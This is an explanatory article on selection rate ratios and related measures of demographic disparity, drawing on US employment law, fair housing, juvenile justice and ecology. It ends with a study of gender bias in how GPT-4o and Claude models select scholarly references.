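# Selection rate ratios: measuring demographic bias in the choices AI models make, and reading values near 1

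## What does a selection rate ratio compare?

A selection rate ratio (SRR) is a demographic group's share of the chosen candidates divided by its share of all the candidates. If women make up 30% of the applicants for a job and 30% of the shortlist, the ratio for women is 1. If they instead make up 24% of the shortlist, it is 0.8. Researchers and auditors apply this kind of measure to AI systems because employers and scholars now use such systems to pick a shortlist from a long list.

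The candidates on the list may be people or documents. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Its *Select Issues* (2023), a technical document on hiring algorithms, lists some of the software employers use: résumé scanners that prioritize applications containing certain keywords, chatbots that reject applicants who do not meet preset requirements, and programs that evaluate video interviews by facial expression and speech pattern. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) describes research tools in which a database supplies possible references and a large language model filters or ranks them before a scholar sees any. In both settings, an outsider can count what went in and what came out without knowing how the model chose. The measure needs only these counts and group labels, which is much of its appeal.

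### The basic terms

The *candidate pool* is the set of people or items from which the model chooses. A group's *pool share* is the fraction of the pool that belongs to that group. The *selected fraction* is the fraction of the whole pool that the model chooses. A group's *selection rate* is the fraction of that group's candidates that the model chooses.

The EEOC illustrates the selection rate with a personality test scored by an algorithm. Eighty White and 40 Black applicants take the test, and 60 people pass it, 48 of them White and 12 Black. The selection rates are 48/80, or 60%, for White applicants and 12/40, or 30%, for Black applicants. Black applicants make up one third of the pool, and half of all applicants (60 of 120) advance.

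Black applicants hold 12 of the 60 places in the next round, which is 20% of the places against 33% of the pool, so their selection rate ratio is 0.6. Dividing their selection rate (30%) by the fraction of the whole pool selected (50%) gives the same result. The selection rate ratio therefore compares a group with the whole pool, including the group itself. The *impact ratio* compares a group with another group, usually the one with the highest selection rate. Here, dividing the Black selection rate by the White one gives an impact ratio of 0.5. Both measures are valid, so a reader who finds an unlabeled "0.6" in an audit needs to check which one it is.

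*Parity* is a ratio of exactly 1, where the model chooses from the groups at equal rates, though not necessarily in equal numbers. In the personality-test example, parity with 60 places to fill would mean 40 White and 20 Black applicants going forward. A ratio below 1 means that the model picks a group less often than expected from its share of the pool, and a ratio above 1 means more often.

Personnel psychologists use the similar term "selection ratio" to mean the number of openings divided by the number of applicants. With 60 openings and 120 applicants, the selection ratio is 0.5, whoever the applicants are. This is similar to the selected fraction and doesn't compare groups. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, published tables for judging how useful a hiring test is in practice. Users of the tables must supply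 the selection ratio, among other quantities, because an employer who has to hire nearly everyone who applies gains little from any test.

### Where the measure comes from

The selection rate ratio comes directly from the *adverse impact ratio* (also called the impact ratio) used in US employment testing. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court adopted the principle that a neutral-looking hiring procedure can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a racial or other protected group and the employer cannot justify it. Enforcing that principle required a way to measure "disproportionately". In 1978 the EEOC and several other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* sets out the calculation in four steps. The employer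 works out each group's selection rate, finds the highest, divides every other rate by it, and checks whether any result is substantially below 1 (below four-fifths, as a rule of thumb). The agencies meant the result to support a first inference and a request for more information from the employer, not to settle whether anyone had discriminated.

The guidelines' legal standing has since weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC also planned to rescind the interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. These developments concern how US agencies use an impact ratio, and the calculation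 itself has not changed since 1978.

Other fields use the same ratio under other names, which *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) brings together. Housing lawyers call it a *disparity ratio* and usually compute it from harms instead of benefits, dividing the percentage of a protected group that a policy hurts by the percentage of everyone else that it hurts. The article also shows that such a ratio does not measure the absolute gap between the groups. If a policy affects 4% of one group and 1% of the other, the ratio is 4. If it affects 88% and 80%, the ratio is only 1.1, though the gap has grown from 3 percentage points to 8. Readers who want to know how many people a disparity affects therefore need to look at the rates themselves.

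Epidemiologists call the same quantity the *risk ratio*, or relative risk. It compares how often an event, usually an illness or a death, occurs in people with and without some exposure, such as to a carcinogen. An impact ratio is a risk ratio in which group membership replaces exposure and selection replaces illness or death. MathWorld's *Relative Risk* notes that the ratio describes an association and that an association alone does not establish a cause. The same caution applies to impact ratios.

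The name "selection rate ratio" for language models comes from a study by He, which tested whether four models favored male or female authors when choosing references. The ratio is a gender's share of the selected references divided by its share of the available ones, so it compares each gender with the pool rather than with the other gender. The name is recent, but anyone who has worked with adverse impact will recognize the quantity.

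### Records of real decisions and experiments with names

The counts in a ratio come from one of two sources, and the same value can mean quite different things depending on the source.

One is the record of decisions an organization has made. In its codified guidelines, the EEOC (2024) asks each employer to keep information showing how its tests and other procedures affect applicants by sex and by race or ethnic group. Such records have an advantage over experiments because they concern real people and real jobs. But real applicants differ in more than their group. Suppose a hiring tool shows a ratio of 0.8 for women. The tool may be marking women down, the men in that pool may have had more of the experience the job calls for, or both. A tool that marks women down can also produce a ratio of 1 if the women who applied were stronger candidates than the men.

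Selection records also reflect how the pool was formed. The EEOC treats identifying candidates as a selection procedure in itself, and excludes from the calculation anyone who withdraws voluntarily. An employer whose advertisements deter most women from applying could therefore select the remaining women at the same rate as men and record a ratio of 1. Similarly, a reference tool's ratio would not show that its underlying database retrieved few papers by women.

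The alternative is to build the pool with a *name-swap design*, in which the experimenter shows a model the same candidate under names that suggest different groups and changes nothing else. He did this with scholarly references, replacing the real authors' names with invented ones that read as clearly male or clearly female and keeping the titles and abstracts the same. If the design also balances factors such as list order and the model still picks one version more often, the quality of the work cannot be the reason.

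Close variants of the design change a cue other than the name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on pairs of anonymized résumés with identical job-relevant content, one of which included sociocultural markers of a demographic group, such as a language. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, because models can favor whichever candidate comes first. A win earned one point and a tie half a point, so a model unaffected by the markers would give the marked résumé an average score of 0.5. If a tie counts as half a selection, dividing this average by one half, each résumé's share of the pool, gives a selection rate ratio. An average of 0.55 corresponds to a ratio of 1.1.

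Controlled experiments can be less realistic. As *Small Changes, Big Impact* acknowledges, a contest between two résumés may not resemble hiring in which an employer evaluates many applicants independently. Details of the task can also change the result. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) asked models to choose between equally qualified candidates, sometimes forcing a choice and sometimes allowing them to abstain. Models selected women more often than men under both rules. For software engineering jobs, however, they favored White over Black applicants when they could abstain, but not when they had to choose. The ratio of those two groups' selection rates under one rule would have been a poor guide to the ratio under the other.

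### The statistical vocabulary

Running an experiment again would probably give a slightly different ratio. Published ratios are therefore usually averages, and they come with some indication of their precision.

A *replicate* is one repetition of an experiment. The experimenter might send the model the same prompt again, keep the task but use a new list of candidates, or switch to a different job. The meaning of the spread among the results depends on what the experimenter varied.

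A *standard error* is an estimate of how much an average would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. If the average ratio is 0.97 with a standard error of 0.02, averages from repeat experiments would typically vary by about 0.02.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated experiments, captures the true value at a stated rate, such as 95%. For the ratio just mentioned, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.93 to 1.01. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which compared how often ten hiring models shut out the same candidates in different demographic variants, used the bootstrap, one of several ways to compute an interval, with 10,000 samples. The bootstrap draws random samples from the existing data, each as large as the original dataset, and bases the interval on how much the result varies between samples.

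A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference and the test's other assumptions held. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for the ratio of 0.97 is about 0.13, so the result is not significant. This does not mean there is a 13% chance that the model treats the groups alike, because the calculation already assumes that it does.

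### Two mistakes to avoid

A value near 1 does not prove equal treatment. A model that favors men for one job and women for another can average out at 1, and the interval in the example above is still consistent with a shortfall of 7%. When a procedure selects most people, the ratio can also be close to 1 even though rejection rates differ greatly. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, a rule that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is about 0.94, but the rule rejects Hispanic people at two and a half times the rate of non-Hispanic White people. The agencies would have counted it as adverse impact.

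A ratio other than 1 does not by itself prove bias. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths mark. If just one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a White one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the White rate just under 19%, reversing the disparity. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from numbers that small without other evidence, but they would if the lower rate persisted long enough to form a pattern.

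## How is the ratio calculated, and what limits its values?

Suppose a model screens 20 job applicants, 5 women and 15 men, and shortlists 2 of the women and 8 of the men. Women make up 25% of the pool and 20% of the shortlist, so their selection rate ratio is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. Men make up 75% of the pool and 80% of the shortlist, so theirs is 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. Dividing the women's selection rate, 2/5 (40%), by the men's, 8/15 (53.3%), gives women an impact ratio of 0.75.

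An audit that reported only the men's ratio of 1.07 would make the model seem close to parity, even though the ratio of 0.75 from the same shortlist is below the four-fifths threshold. Both ratios are correct, and the large gap between them follows from simple algebra.

### The formulas

Write n for the number of candidates in the pool and k for the number the model chooses. Group g supplies n_g of the candidates, and the model chooses k_g of them. The selection rate ratio is

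SRR_g = (k_g / k) / (n_g / n)

Rearranging the same four counts gives

SRR_g = (k_g / n_g) / (k / n)

which is the group's selection rate divided by the selected fraction. For the women in the example this is 0.40/0.50, again 0.80. The rearranged form is handy when an audit publishes selection rates and leaves out the shares.

The study that named the measure defines the numerator in its text as the proportion of selected references that belong to gender g. But its notation for the numerator is P(selected|g), which normally means the selection rate, or the probability that the model selects a member of group g. A reader who followed the notation instead of the text would divide the women's selection rate of 0.40 by their pool share of 0.25 and get 1.6, making a shortfall look like an advantage.

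The impact ratio of group a to group b is

(k_a / n_a) / (k_b / n_b) = SRR_a / SRR_b

because the selected fraction k/n appears in both SRRs and cancels. Here 0.80/1.067 is 0.75. If a pool has only two groups, one group's shares are enough. Writing r for the group's share of the chosen and p for its pool share,

impact ratio = r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r))

This version comes from *Quantitative Measurement of Food Selection* (Jacobs, 1974), a paper on measuring what animals choose to eat. For the women, it gives (0.20 × 0.75)/(0.25 × 0.80), which is again 0.75.

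The *normalized selection difference* (NSD) is the difference between two selection rates divided by their sum. He subtracts the female rate from the male one, so a positive value means that the model favors men. In the example the NSD is (0.533 − 0.400)/(0.533 + 0.400), or about 0.14. It contains no information beyond the impact ratio. If R is the men's selection rate divided by the women's, then

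NSD = (R − 1) / (R + 1)  and  R = (1 + NSD) / (1 − NSD)

When R is 1.33, the NSD is 0.14, and the second formula converts the NSD back to R. Close to parity, the NSD is about half of R's distance from 1. An NSD of 0.05 corresponds to an impact ratio of about 1.11, and a ratio at the four-fifths mark corresponds to an NSD with a magnitude of 0.11. Reading an NSD as a percentage shortfall therefore underestimates the disparity by about half.

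The NSD does have one advantage over a ratio. It is symmetric, so swapping the two groups changes only its sign. Ratios are not symmetric, because values unfavorable to a group lie between 0 and 1, while favorable values can be any number above 1. The women's 0.75 and the men's 1.33 describe the same disparity, but 0.75 is 0.25 away from parity and 1.33 is 0.33 away. This asymmetry also distorts averages. If a model favors men on one list and women on another by the same factor, so that the women's impact ratios are 0.75 and 1.33, their mean is 1.04 instead of 1. Taking logarithms before averaging removes this distortion. *Resource Selection by the California Condor (Gymnogyps californianus) Relative to Terrestrial-Based Habitats* did so for the ratios it used to compare habitats, so that a ratio of ½ would be as far from parity as a ratio of 2.

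### Rate differences and odds ratios

Two more measures use the same counts. The *rate difference* subtracts one selection rate from the other. In the example it is 13.3 percentage points, so about 13 more of every 100 women in such pools would be selected at the men's rate.

A high ratio can go with a small gap, as the fair housing figures showed, and also with a comparatively low rate of harm to the disadvantaged group. *Racial and Ethnic Disparity*, a literature review from the US Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP), compares the rates at which states hold young people in residential facilities. Massachusetts held 133 of every 100,000 Black youths and 19 of every 100,000 white youths, a ratio of 7.0. Indiana held 298 and 138, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio in Massachusetts was about three times the ratio in Indiana, but a Black youth in Indiana was more than twice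 as likely to be in a facility as one in Massachusetts.

Conversely, the same gap can produce very different ratios. A blog post from IPMA-HR, an association for public-sector human resources staff, gives an example with a gap of 5 percentage points. If an employer hires 90% of minority applicants and 95% of majority applicants, the impact ratio is 0.95. If it hires 5% and 10%, the ratio is 0.50.

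The *odds ratio* replaces selection rates with odds, the number chosen divided by the number rejected. The women's odds are 2 to 3 (0.67) and the men's are 8 to 7 (1.14), so the women's odds ratio is 0.58. Women are still 75% as likely as men to reach the shortlist, not 58%. When the two rates differ, the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the impact ratio, and the two are close only when the model chooses a small fraction of each group. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* cites an epidemiology review that preferred the ratio of rates for common outcomes because it is easier to interpret. The odds ratio is still useful for analyzing how the other measures behave, as the discussion of the selected fraction below shows.

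| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's SRR | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Men's SRR | 0.80 / 0.75 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.400 / 0.533 | 0.75 | 1 |
| NSD (men minus women) | 0.133 / 0.933 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Rate difference | 53.3% − 40.0% | 13.3 points | 0 |
| Women's odds ratio | (2/3) / (8/7) | 0.58 | 1 |

### Why the majority's ratio stays close to 1

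Multiplying a group's SRR by its pool share gives its share of the chosen. Those shares must add up to 1, so the average of all the groups' SRRs, weighted by pool share, is exactly 1 for any shortlist, fair or unfair. In the example, 0.25 × 0.80 plus 0.75 × 1.067 is 0.20 plus 0.80, which equals 1.

If there are two groups and the minority's pool share is p, the constraint becomes

SRR_minority − 1 = −((1 − p) / p) × (SRR_majority − 1)

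If the minority's share of the pool is p, its ratio is (1 − p)/p times as far from 1 as the majority's, in the opposite direction. When women are 25% of the pool, the multiplier is 3, so if the men's ratio is 0.067 above 1, the women's is 0.20 below it. When the minority is 5% of the pool, the multiplier is 19, and a majority ratio of 1.01 implies a minority ratio of 0.81. The majority's ratio changes less because the places the minority loses are spread over a larger group. A majority SRR near 1 is therefore very weak evidence of equal treatment, and an audit of a lopsided pool should always report the minority's SRR.

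It also follows that when there are only two groups, their SRRs amount to one finding. The ecologists Aebischer and Robertson (1994), in *Testing for Resource Use and Selection by Marine Birds*, criticized a method that tested each type of habitat or food separately, as if the results were independent. They noted that with only two types, the two tests are the same, so a significant preference for one type automatically produces an apparent avoidance of the other. An audit makes the same mistake if it reports "the model over-selects men" and "the model under-selects women" as separate results.

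With three or more groups, the link is looser but can mislead more. In a pool of 40 White, 40 Asian and 20 Black applicants, a model might pick half of the White applicants, half of the Asian applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants, for a total of 45 people. The SRR is then 0.56 for Black applicants and 1.11 for each of the other groups. A reader might conclude that the model has a preference for Asian applicants, when it has only picked Black applicants at a lower rate. Aebischer, Robertson and Kenward (1993), in *Compositional Analysis of Habitat Use from Animal Radio-Tracking Data*, warned that an animal's avoidance of one habitat will "almost invariably" lead to an apparent preference for others. Impact ratios avoid the confusion here because the ratio between White and Asian applicants is 1, and the ratio of Black applicants to either is 0.5.

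### Ceilings, floors and whole numbers

In principle a ratio can take any value from zero upward, but in a particular pool its range is often much narrower, because the model cannot choose more members of a group than the group contains, or more than there are places. If the group fills every place, its share of the chosen is 1 and its SRR is n/n_g. If the model chooses every member of the group, the group's selection rate is 1 and its SRR is n/k. The highest possible SRR is the smaller of these two values.

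For the women in the example, n/n_g is 4 and n/k is 2, so their SRR cannot exceed 2, the value it would have if all five were on the shortlist. For the men, n/n_g is 1.33 and n/k is 2, so their SRR cannot exceed 1.33. Because there are only five women to choose, at least five of the ten places must go to men, so the men's SRR cannot fall below 0.67, while the women's can fall to 0. The men's 1.07 and the women's 0.80 are each one fifth of the way from parity to the most extreme value possible in that direction, even though 0.80 is further from 1.

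A large disparity can seem moderate if readers overlook the ratio's upper limit. OJJDP's *Analyzing Data To Identify the Extent of the Problem* explains an index with the same formula as the SRR, using a population of 4,500 juveniles, 720 of them minorities. The justice system is involved with 2,000 juveniles, including 640 of the minority juveniles. Minorities are 32% of those involved and 16% of the population, which gives an index of 2. That is close to the maximum for this population, which is n/k = 4,500/2,000 = 2.25. The system is involved with 89% of the minority juveniles and 36% of the others.

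The NSD has a similar limitation, although its formula allows values from −1 to +1. In the 20-person pool, it reaches +1 if the shortlist includes no women. If the shortlist includes all five women, men fill the other five places, the selection rates are 100% and 33%, and the NSD is −0.5. The strongest possible preference for women therefore scores only half as far from zero as the strongest possible preference for men. Krebs (2021), in a textbook chapter on how animals use resources, includes among the criteria for a good preference index that its maximum should be attainable whatever the mix on offer. Neither the SRR nor the NSD meets this criterion when the number of places is fixed.

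The shortlist can include only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 women, which further limits the women's SRR to 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 or 2. Parity would require 2.5 women. With two women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. With three, the selection rates are 60% for women and 46.7% for men, and the men's impact ratio is 0.78. One sex or the other must therefore fall below four-fifths on any ten-person shortlist from this pool, however fair the model is. A single list from a small pool reveals very little about a model, and only an average over many lists can come close to 1.

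### How the selected fraction moves the ratio

An employer who shortlists half the applicants and one who shortlists the top 5% can get different ratios from the same model, even if the model's preference is identical in both cases.

Suppose a model scores every candidate and the employer selects everyone above a cutoff. There are the same number of men and women, and they are equally qualified, but the model adds a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) to each man's score. If the scores follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the men's odds ratio is about 1.2 wherever the cutoff falls, but the impact ratio varies with the cutoff.

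| Selected fraction | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Men's rate ÷ women's | Women's rejection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.43% | 4.57% | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 21.46% | 18.54% | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 52.28% | 47.72% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 90.82% | 89.18% | 1.02 | 1.18 |

A tester who had the model choose half the pool would record an impact ratio of 1.10, but an employer who then used it to pick the top 5% would get 1.19, almost twice as far above 1. If the model selected 90% of the pool, the ratio would be 1.02, which would probably go unnoticed. A model that selects everyone has a ratio of exactly 1, regardless of how it scores them.

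Real scores may not follow this curve, and a language model that returns a list of names may have no scores in the ordinary sense. The general tendency holds regardless, because a selection rate can't exceed 100%. As IPMA-HR notes, if a minority group's selection rate is above 80%, its impact ratio must be above 0.80, since the other group's rate is at most 100%. An employer can therefore pass the four-fifths test by advancing nearly everyone at the tested stage and making most of its cuts later.

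So a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the items was selected. If one study reports a ratio of 1.05 and another reports 1.15, the difference may come from the models, or it may arise because the models in the first study chose ten items out of 20 and those in the second chose ten out of 48.

### Selection against rejection

The values in the table's last column change in the opposite direction from those in the column before it. The EEOC's arrest-record rule was an example, with similar selection rates but very different rejection rates.

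If 98% of one group and 99% of another pass a screening test, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.99, but the ratio of their rejection rates (2% and 1%) is 2. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* reports an example in which 98.60% of minority applicants and 99.95% of white applicants passed an employment test. The ratio of pass rates is again about 0.99, but minority applicants failed 28 times as often. In *Black v. City of Akron* (1987), a US federal appeals court dismissed the argument that employment cases should compare failure rates, although housing cases usually compare rates of harm.

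The ratio can change a lot depending on whether a decision is described as hiring or firing. In another of IPMA-HR's examples, a company lays off a group of employees and then rehires 80% of the older ones and 90% of the younger ones. If this is treated as hiring, the impact ratio for older workers is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths test. But if it is treated as firing, older workers lost their jobs at twice the rate of younger ones, 20% compared with 10%.

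The rejection ratio is the reciprocal of the impact ratio only when the two groups' selection rates are equal or add up to 100%. In the 20-person example, the model rejects 60% of the women and 46.7% of the men, so the women's rejection ratio is 1.29, but the reciprocal of their impact ratio of 0.75 is 1.33. The odds ratio does become its reciprocal when selection and rejection are swapped. A group's odds ratio also equals its impact ratio multiplied by the other group's rejection ratio. In the example, multiplying the men's impact ratio of 1.33 by the women's rejection ratio of 1.29 gives the men's odds ratio of 1.71. In the table above, the last two columns multiply to 1.2 in every row, apart from rounding.

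The better ratio to use depends on what happens to people at that stage. If a tool removes a few applicants and everyone else gets an interview, the rejection ratio is more informative because removal is the consequential event. If a tool picks ten references from thousands of papers, the rejection ratio is useless. With selection rates of 1% and 2%, papers from the less favored group would be half as likely to appear, yet the rejection ratio would be 1.01. Publishing both groups' selection rates lets readers calculate either ratio.

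### What ecologists learned about comparing pools

Ecologists have used a ratio of this form since the 1930s to test whether an animal eats a food more often than expected from the food's abundance. They call it the *forage ratio*, or the *selection ratio* or *selection index* when the resource isn't food. It divides a resource's share of what the animal uses by its share of what is available. In one of Krebs's examples, a grass made up 3.6% of the diet of meadow voles and 0.3% of the vegetation around them, which gives a forage ratio of 12.

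Another example compares moose tracks across four habitats in Minnesota. The edge of the forest covered 10.4% of the area and had 25.6% of the tracks, a ratio of 2.47. The forest itself covered 45.5% and had 34.2%, a ratio of 0.75. Because the forest covered so much of the area, its ratio could not have exceeded 2.20 even if it had every track, so it could never have matched the edge's 2.47.

Jacobs identified the general problem in 1974. An animal's preference between two foods is constant if it eats each one at a constant rate relative to that food's abundance, but the forage ratio still changes whenever the mix of foods does. As one food comes to make up nearly everything available, its ratio approaches 1, and the same happens to an SRR. In the next table, the women's impact ratio stays at 0.75 and only the share of women in the pool changes.

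| Women's pool share | Women's SRR | Men's SRR | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 1.31 | 0.75 |

If a model picked women at three quarters of the men's rate in both nursing and engineering, the women's SRR could still be 0.92 in nursing and 0.80 in engineering. Someone comparing those two values might wrongly conclude that the model was fairer to women in nursing. Jacobs considered the forage ratio useless for comparing foods of different abundance and proposed two replacements. One is the ratio of the rates at which the animal consumes each food, which has the same form as the impact ratio. The other divides the difference between those rates by their sum, as the NSD does.

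Agencies that monitor juvenile justice had the same problem. According to OJJDP, shares are hard to compare across jurisdictions or over time when the makeup of the population differs, and disparities can look smaller where minorities are the majority. From 2002 to 2018 the office measured disparities with a relative rate index, which divides the minority rate by the white rate. It has since gone back to asking states for proportions. The two measures can differ considerably. Black youths are 15% of young people in the United States and 41% of those in residential placement, which gives an SRR of 2.7, while their placement rate is 4.4 times that of white youths.

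The ratio also depends on what counts as available, which researchers often decide somewhat arbitrarily, as Johnson noted in *The Comparison of Usage and Availability Measurements for Evaluating Resource Preference* (1980). Krebs reproduces Johnson's hypothetical example of an animal with three foods. Food x makes up 60% of the environment but only 2% of the diet. Food y makes up 30% of the environment and 43% of the diet, so its forage ratio is 1.43 and the animal seems to prefer it. If the researcher decides that x is not food and leaves it out, y becomes 75% of the environment and 44% of the diet. Its ratio drops to 0.59, and the animal now seems to avoid it. The ratio between y and the third food, z, is about 0.26 either way. Similarly, in hiring, counting or leaving out a batch of applicants with no chance of selection could move another group's SRR from one side of 1 to the other. It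 would not affect the impact ratio between two groups that had no members in the batch.

Researchers also disagree about what "no preference" should mean when there are many options. In 1982 the ecologist Martin Lechowicz compared several preference indices, now implemented in the software package *electivity* (Quintans, 2019), using data on gypsy moths and the trees they feed on. Sugar maple accounted for 15.6% of the available foliage and 7.7% of what the insects used, so its forage ratio was 0.49, well below parity. But the index that Lechowicz recommended gave it a slightly positive score of 0.08. That index compares each tree's ratio with the unweighted average for all the trees, so rare species count as much as common ones, and many of the other species had even lower ratios than sugar maple. All but one of the indices ranked the trees in nearly the same order. The indices differed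 mainly in where they placed neutrality, which makes values near 1 harder to interpret.

Jacobs's replacements correct for a changing mix but not for a changing selected fraction. Ecologists call this second problem depletion. When an animal eats a large part of what is available, its favorite food runs short and it has to eat others, so its diet looks less selective than its preferences are. Krebs describes a fish offered prey of three colors. When the experimenters replaced each item the fish ate, it took the most popular color 3.75 times as often as the least popular. When they did not, it ate 54% of the most popular color and 20% of the least popular, a ratio of 2.7. A correction by the statistician Bryan Manly, which compares the logarithms of the fractions left uneaten, raises the ratio to 3.4.

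A model that fills ten places from a pool of 20 also depletes its pool. Manly's formula would change the women's impact ratio in the running example from 0.75 to 0.67. That figure is only a rough indication, because Manly recommended the formula for cases with more than ten items of each type eaten and more than ten left, and because the formula assumes that the model picks candidates one at a time with a constant preference.

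That assumption may fail, because preferences can depend on what is available. Stevens, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Large-Scale Disturbance on Animal Space Use*, tracked greater sage-grouse in Idaho before and after a fire burned more than 40,000 hectares of sagebrush. The birds' selection of several kinds of vegetation changed with the amount available, and models fitted to pre-fire data predicted their behavior afterward poorly. An impact ratio has a similar limit. It removes the arithmetic effect of the pool's makeup, so two pools can be compared fairly, but a model that gives women a ratio of 0.75 when they are a quarter of the pool may treat them differently when they are half of it.

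## What did the study of AI reference selection find with this ratio?

A model may treat a group differently depending on its share of the pool, so He varied the gender mix in the experiment that introduced the term "selection rate ratio". GPT-4o favored male-authored references whenever one gender outnumbered the other. Two Claude models mostly favored whichever gender was in the majority. The effects were small on average. GPT-4o selected male-authored references at rates 2% to 9% higher than female-authored ones, depending on the comparison.

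### The experiment

The study used 660 research articles published in April and May 2024, 30 from each of 22 fields. Each article supplied 50 candidate references from its own reference list. Its authors had thought all 50 worth citing, so the model probably faced closer decisions than it would with raw search results. A weak influence, such as an author's name, can more easily change a close decision.

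Each reference had two invented sets of English author names, one all male and one all female, with the same number of authors in each (between two and five). He gave the model an article's title and abstract, along with the authors, titles and abstracts of 20, 30 or 48 references, and asked it to list the most relevant references, usually ten, in order of relevance. He tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. He set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, so repeating a prompt would usually give much the same answer.

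In the study, He rotated the names so that every reference appeared under both genders. For example, when 5 of the 20 references in a pool had female authors, the model saw four versions of the list. Each version gave female names to a different five references and male names to the other 15. Across the four versions, every reference appeared once with a female name and three times with a male name, in an equivalent position. Another set of lists reversed the genders, making men the minority. Balanced pools, where each gender had half the references, needed only two versions.

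### The ratio for a single reference

The study calculated the SRR separately for each reference. The numerator is the share of the reference's selections that occurred under a given gender, and the denominator is the share of its appearances under that gender. For a reference that appeared once as female-authored and three times as male-authored, the denominator is 0.25 for female and 0.75 for male.

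| Versions in which the model picks the reference | Female SRR | Male SRR |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 |
| Only the three with male names | 0 | 1.33 |
| Only the one with female names | 4 | 0 |
| The one with female names and one with male names | 2 | 0.67 |
| None | undefined | undefined |

These values follow the paper's text rather than its notation. If the numerator were a selection rate, as the notation implies, a reference picked every time would have a female SRR of 1/0.25 = 4 and a male SRR of 1/0.75 = 1.33, even though the names made no difference. The reported results also fit the text better, because many are close to 1.

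The last row is undefined because a reference with no selections has no shares to compare. He does not explain how such references entered the averages, but the obvious choice is to leave them out. References in the top row do count, and each contributes exactly 1, so papers the model would pick under any name pull the average toward parity, although He does not discuss this.

References that the model always picks can pull the average strongly toward 1. Suppose the model picks the same 8 references in all four versions of a 20-item list and ignores another 8 every time. That leaves four borderline papers competing for two places. In each version, one of the four has female authors, and the model always passes over it. The borderline papers then each have a female SRR of 0 and the 8 certain picks each have 1, so the average across these 12 is 8/12, or 0.67. The model would seem to select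 women at two thirds of the expected rate, even though it never chose them in a close decision. How far He's averages understate the effect on close decisions depends on how many references the model always picked, which the paper does not report.

The same choices produce a different SRR if an analyst adds up the counts before calculating the ratio. In every version in this example, the model selects 2 of 5 female-authored references and 8 of 15 male-authored ones. These are the same numbers as in the 20-applicant shortlist above, so the SRR from totals is also 0.80 for female-authored references. Totals give more weight to papers that the model picks often, while He's average gives equal weight to every paper picked at least once, so the two kinds of SRR are not interchangeable.

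The second measure in He's paper, the NSD, does use totals, summed over all versions of a list. The paper prints NSDs in a table but shows SRRs only as points on graphs, so the NSDs are easier to check.

### Results in unbalanced and balanced pools

The study compared the genders in two ways. The first compared male-authored and female-authored references within a pool, for example on lists where men were the majority. The second compared female-authored references on lists where women were the minority with male-authored references on lists where men were the minority. Matching the genders' positions in this way removes any general advantage of being in the majority.

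GPT-4o selected men at a higher rate when men were the minority than it selected women when women were the minority, and the difference was statistically significant in every unbalanced condition. It also favored men when each gender was the majority. For the other three models, the SRRs in these matched comparisons "hover around 1" and most differences were not significant.

Results within pools were different. In male-majority pools of at least 30 references, every model except GPT-4o-mini consistently favored men. When women were the majority, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku leaned toward women, but GPT-4o still leaned toward men.

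The table gives the overall NSDs. Positive values mean that the model favored men.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gender as the minority | 0.042 | 0.019 | −0.011 | −0.001 |
| Each gender as the majority | 0.009 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Within pools with a female majority | 0.020 | 0.011 | −0.030 | −0.021 |
| Within pools with a male majority | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

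GPT-4o's four values correspond to male-to-female impact ratios of about 1.09, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06. If the 1.06 ratio applied when the model selected ten references from a pool of 48, 8 of them female-authored, it would select an average of about 1.58 female-authored references, compared with 1.67 under equal treatment. That is roughly one fewer female-authored reference in every 12 lists.

In balanced pools, He found no significant difference for any model at any pool size. This is puzzling for GPT-4o, because a general preference for male names should also appear in balanced pools. The result doesn't show whether the preference depends on an imbalance or the balanced test was too weak to detect it. The balanced test had less data, because each balanced pool required only two lists per article, compared with eight for the 20-item pools with a minority of five.

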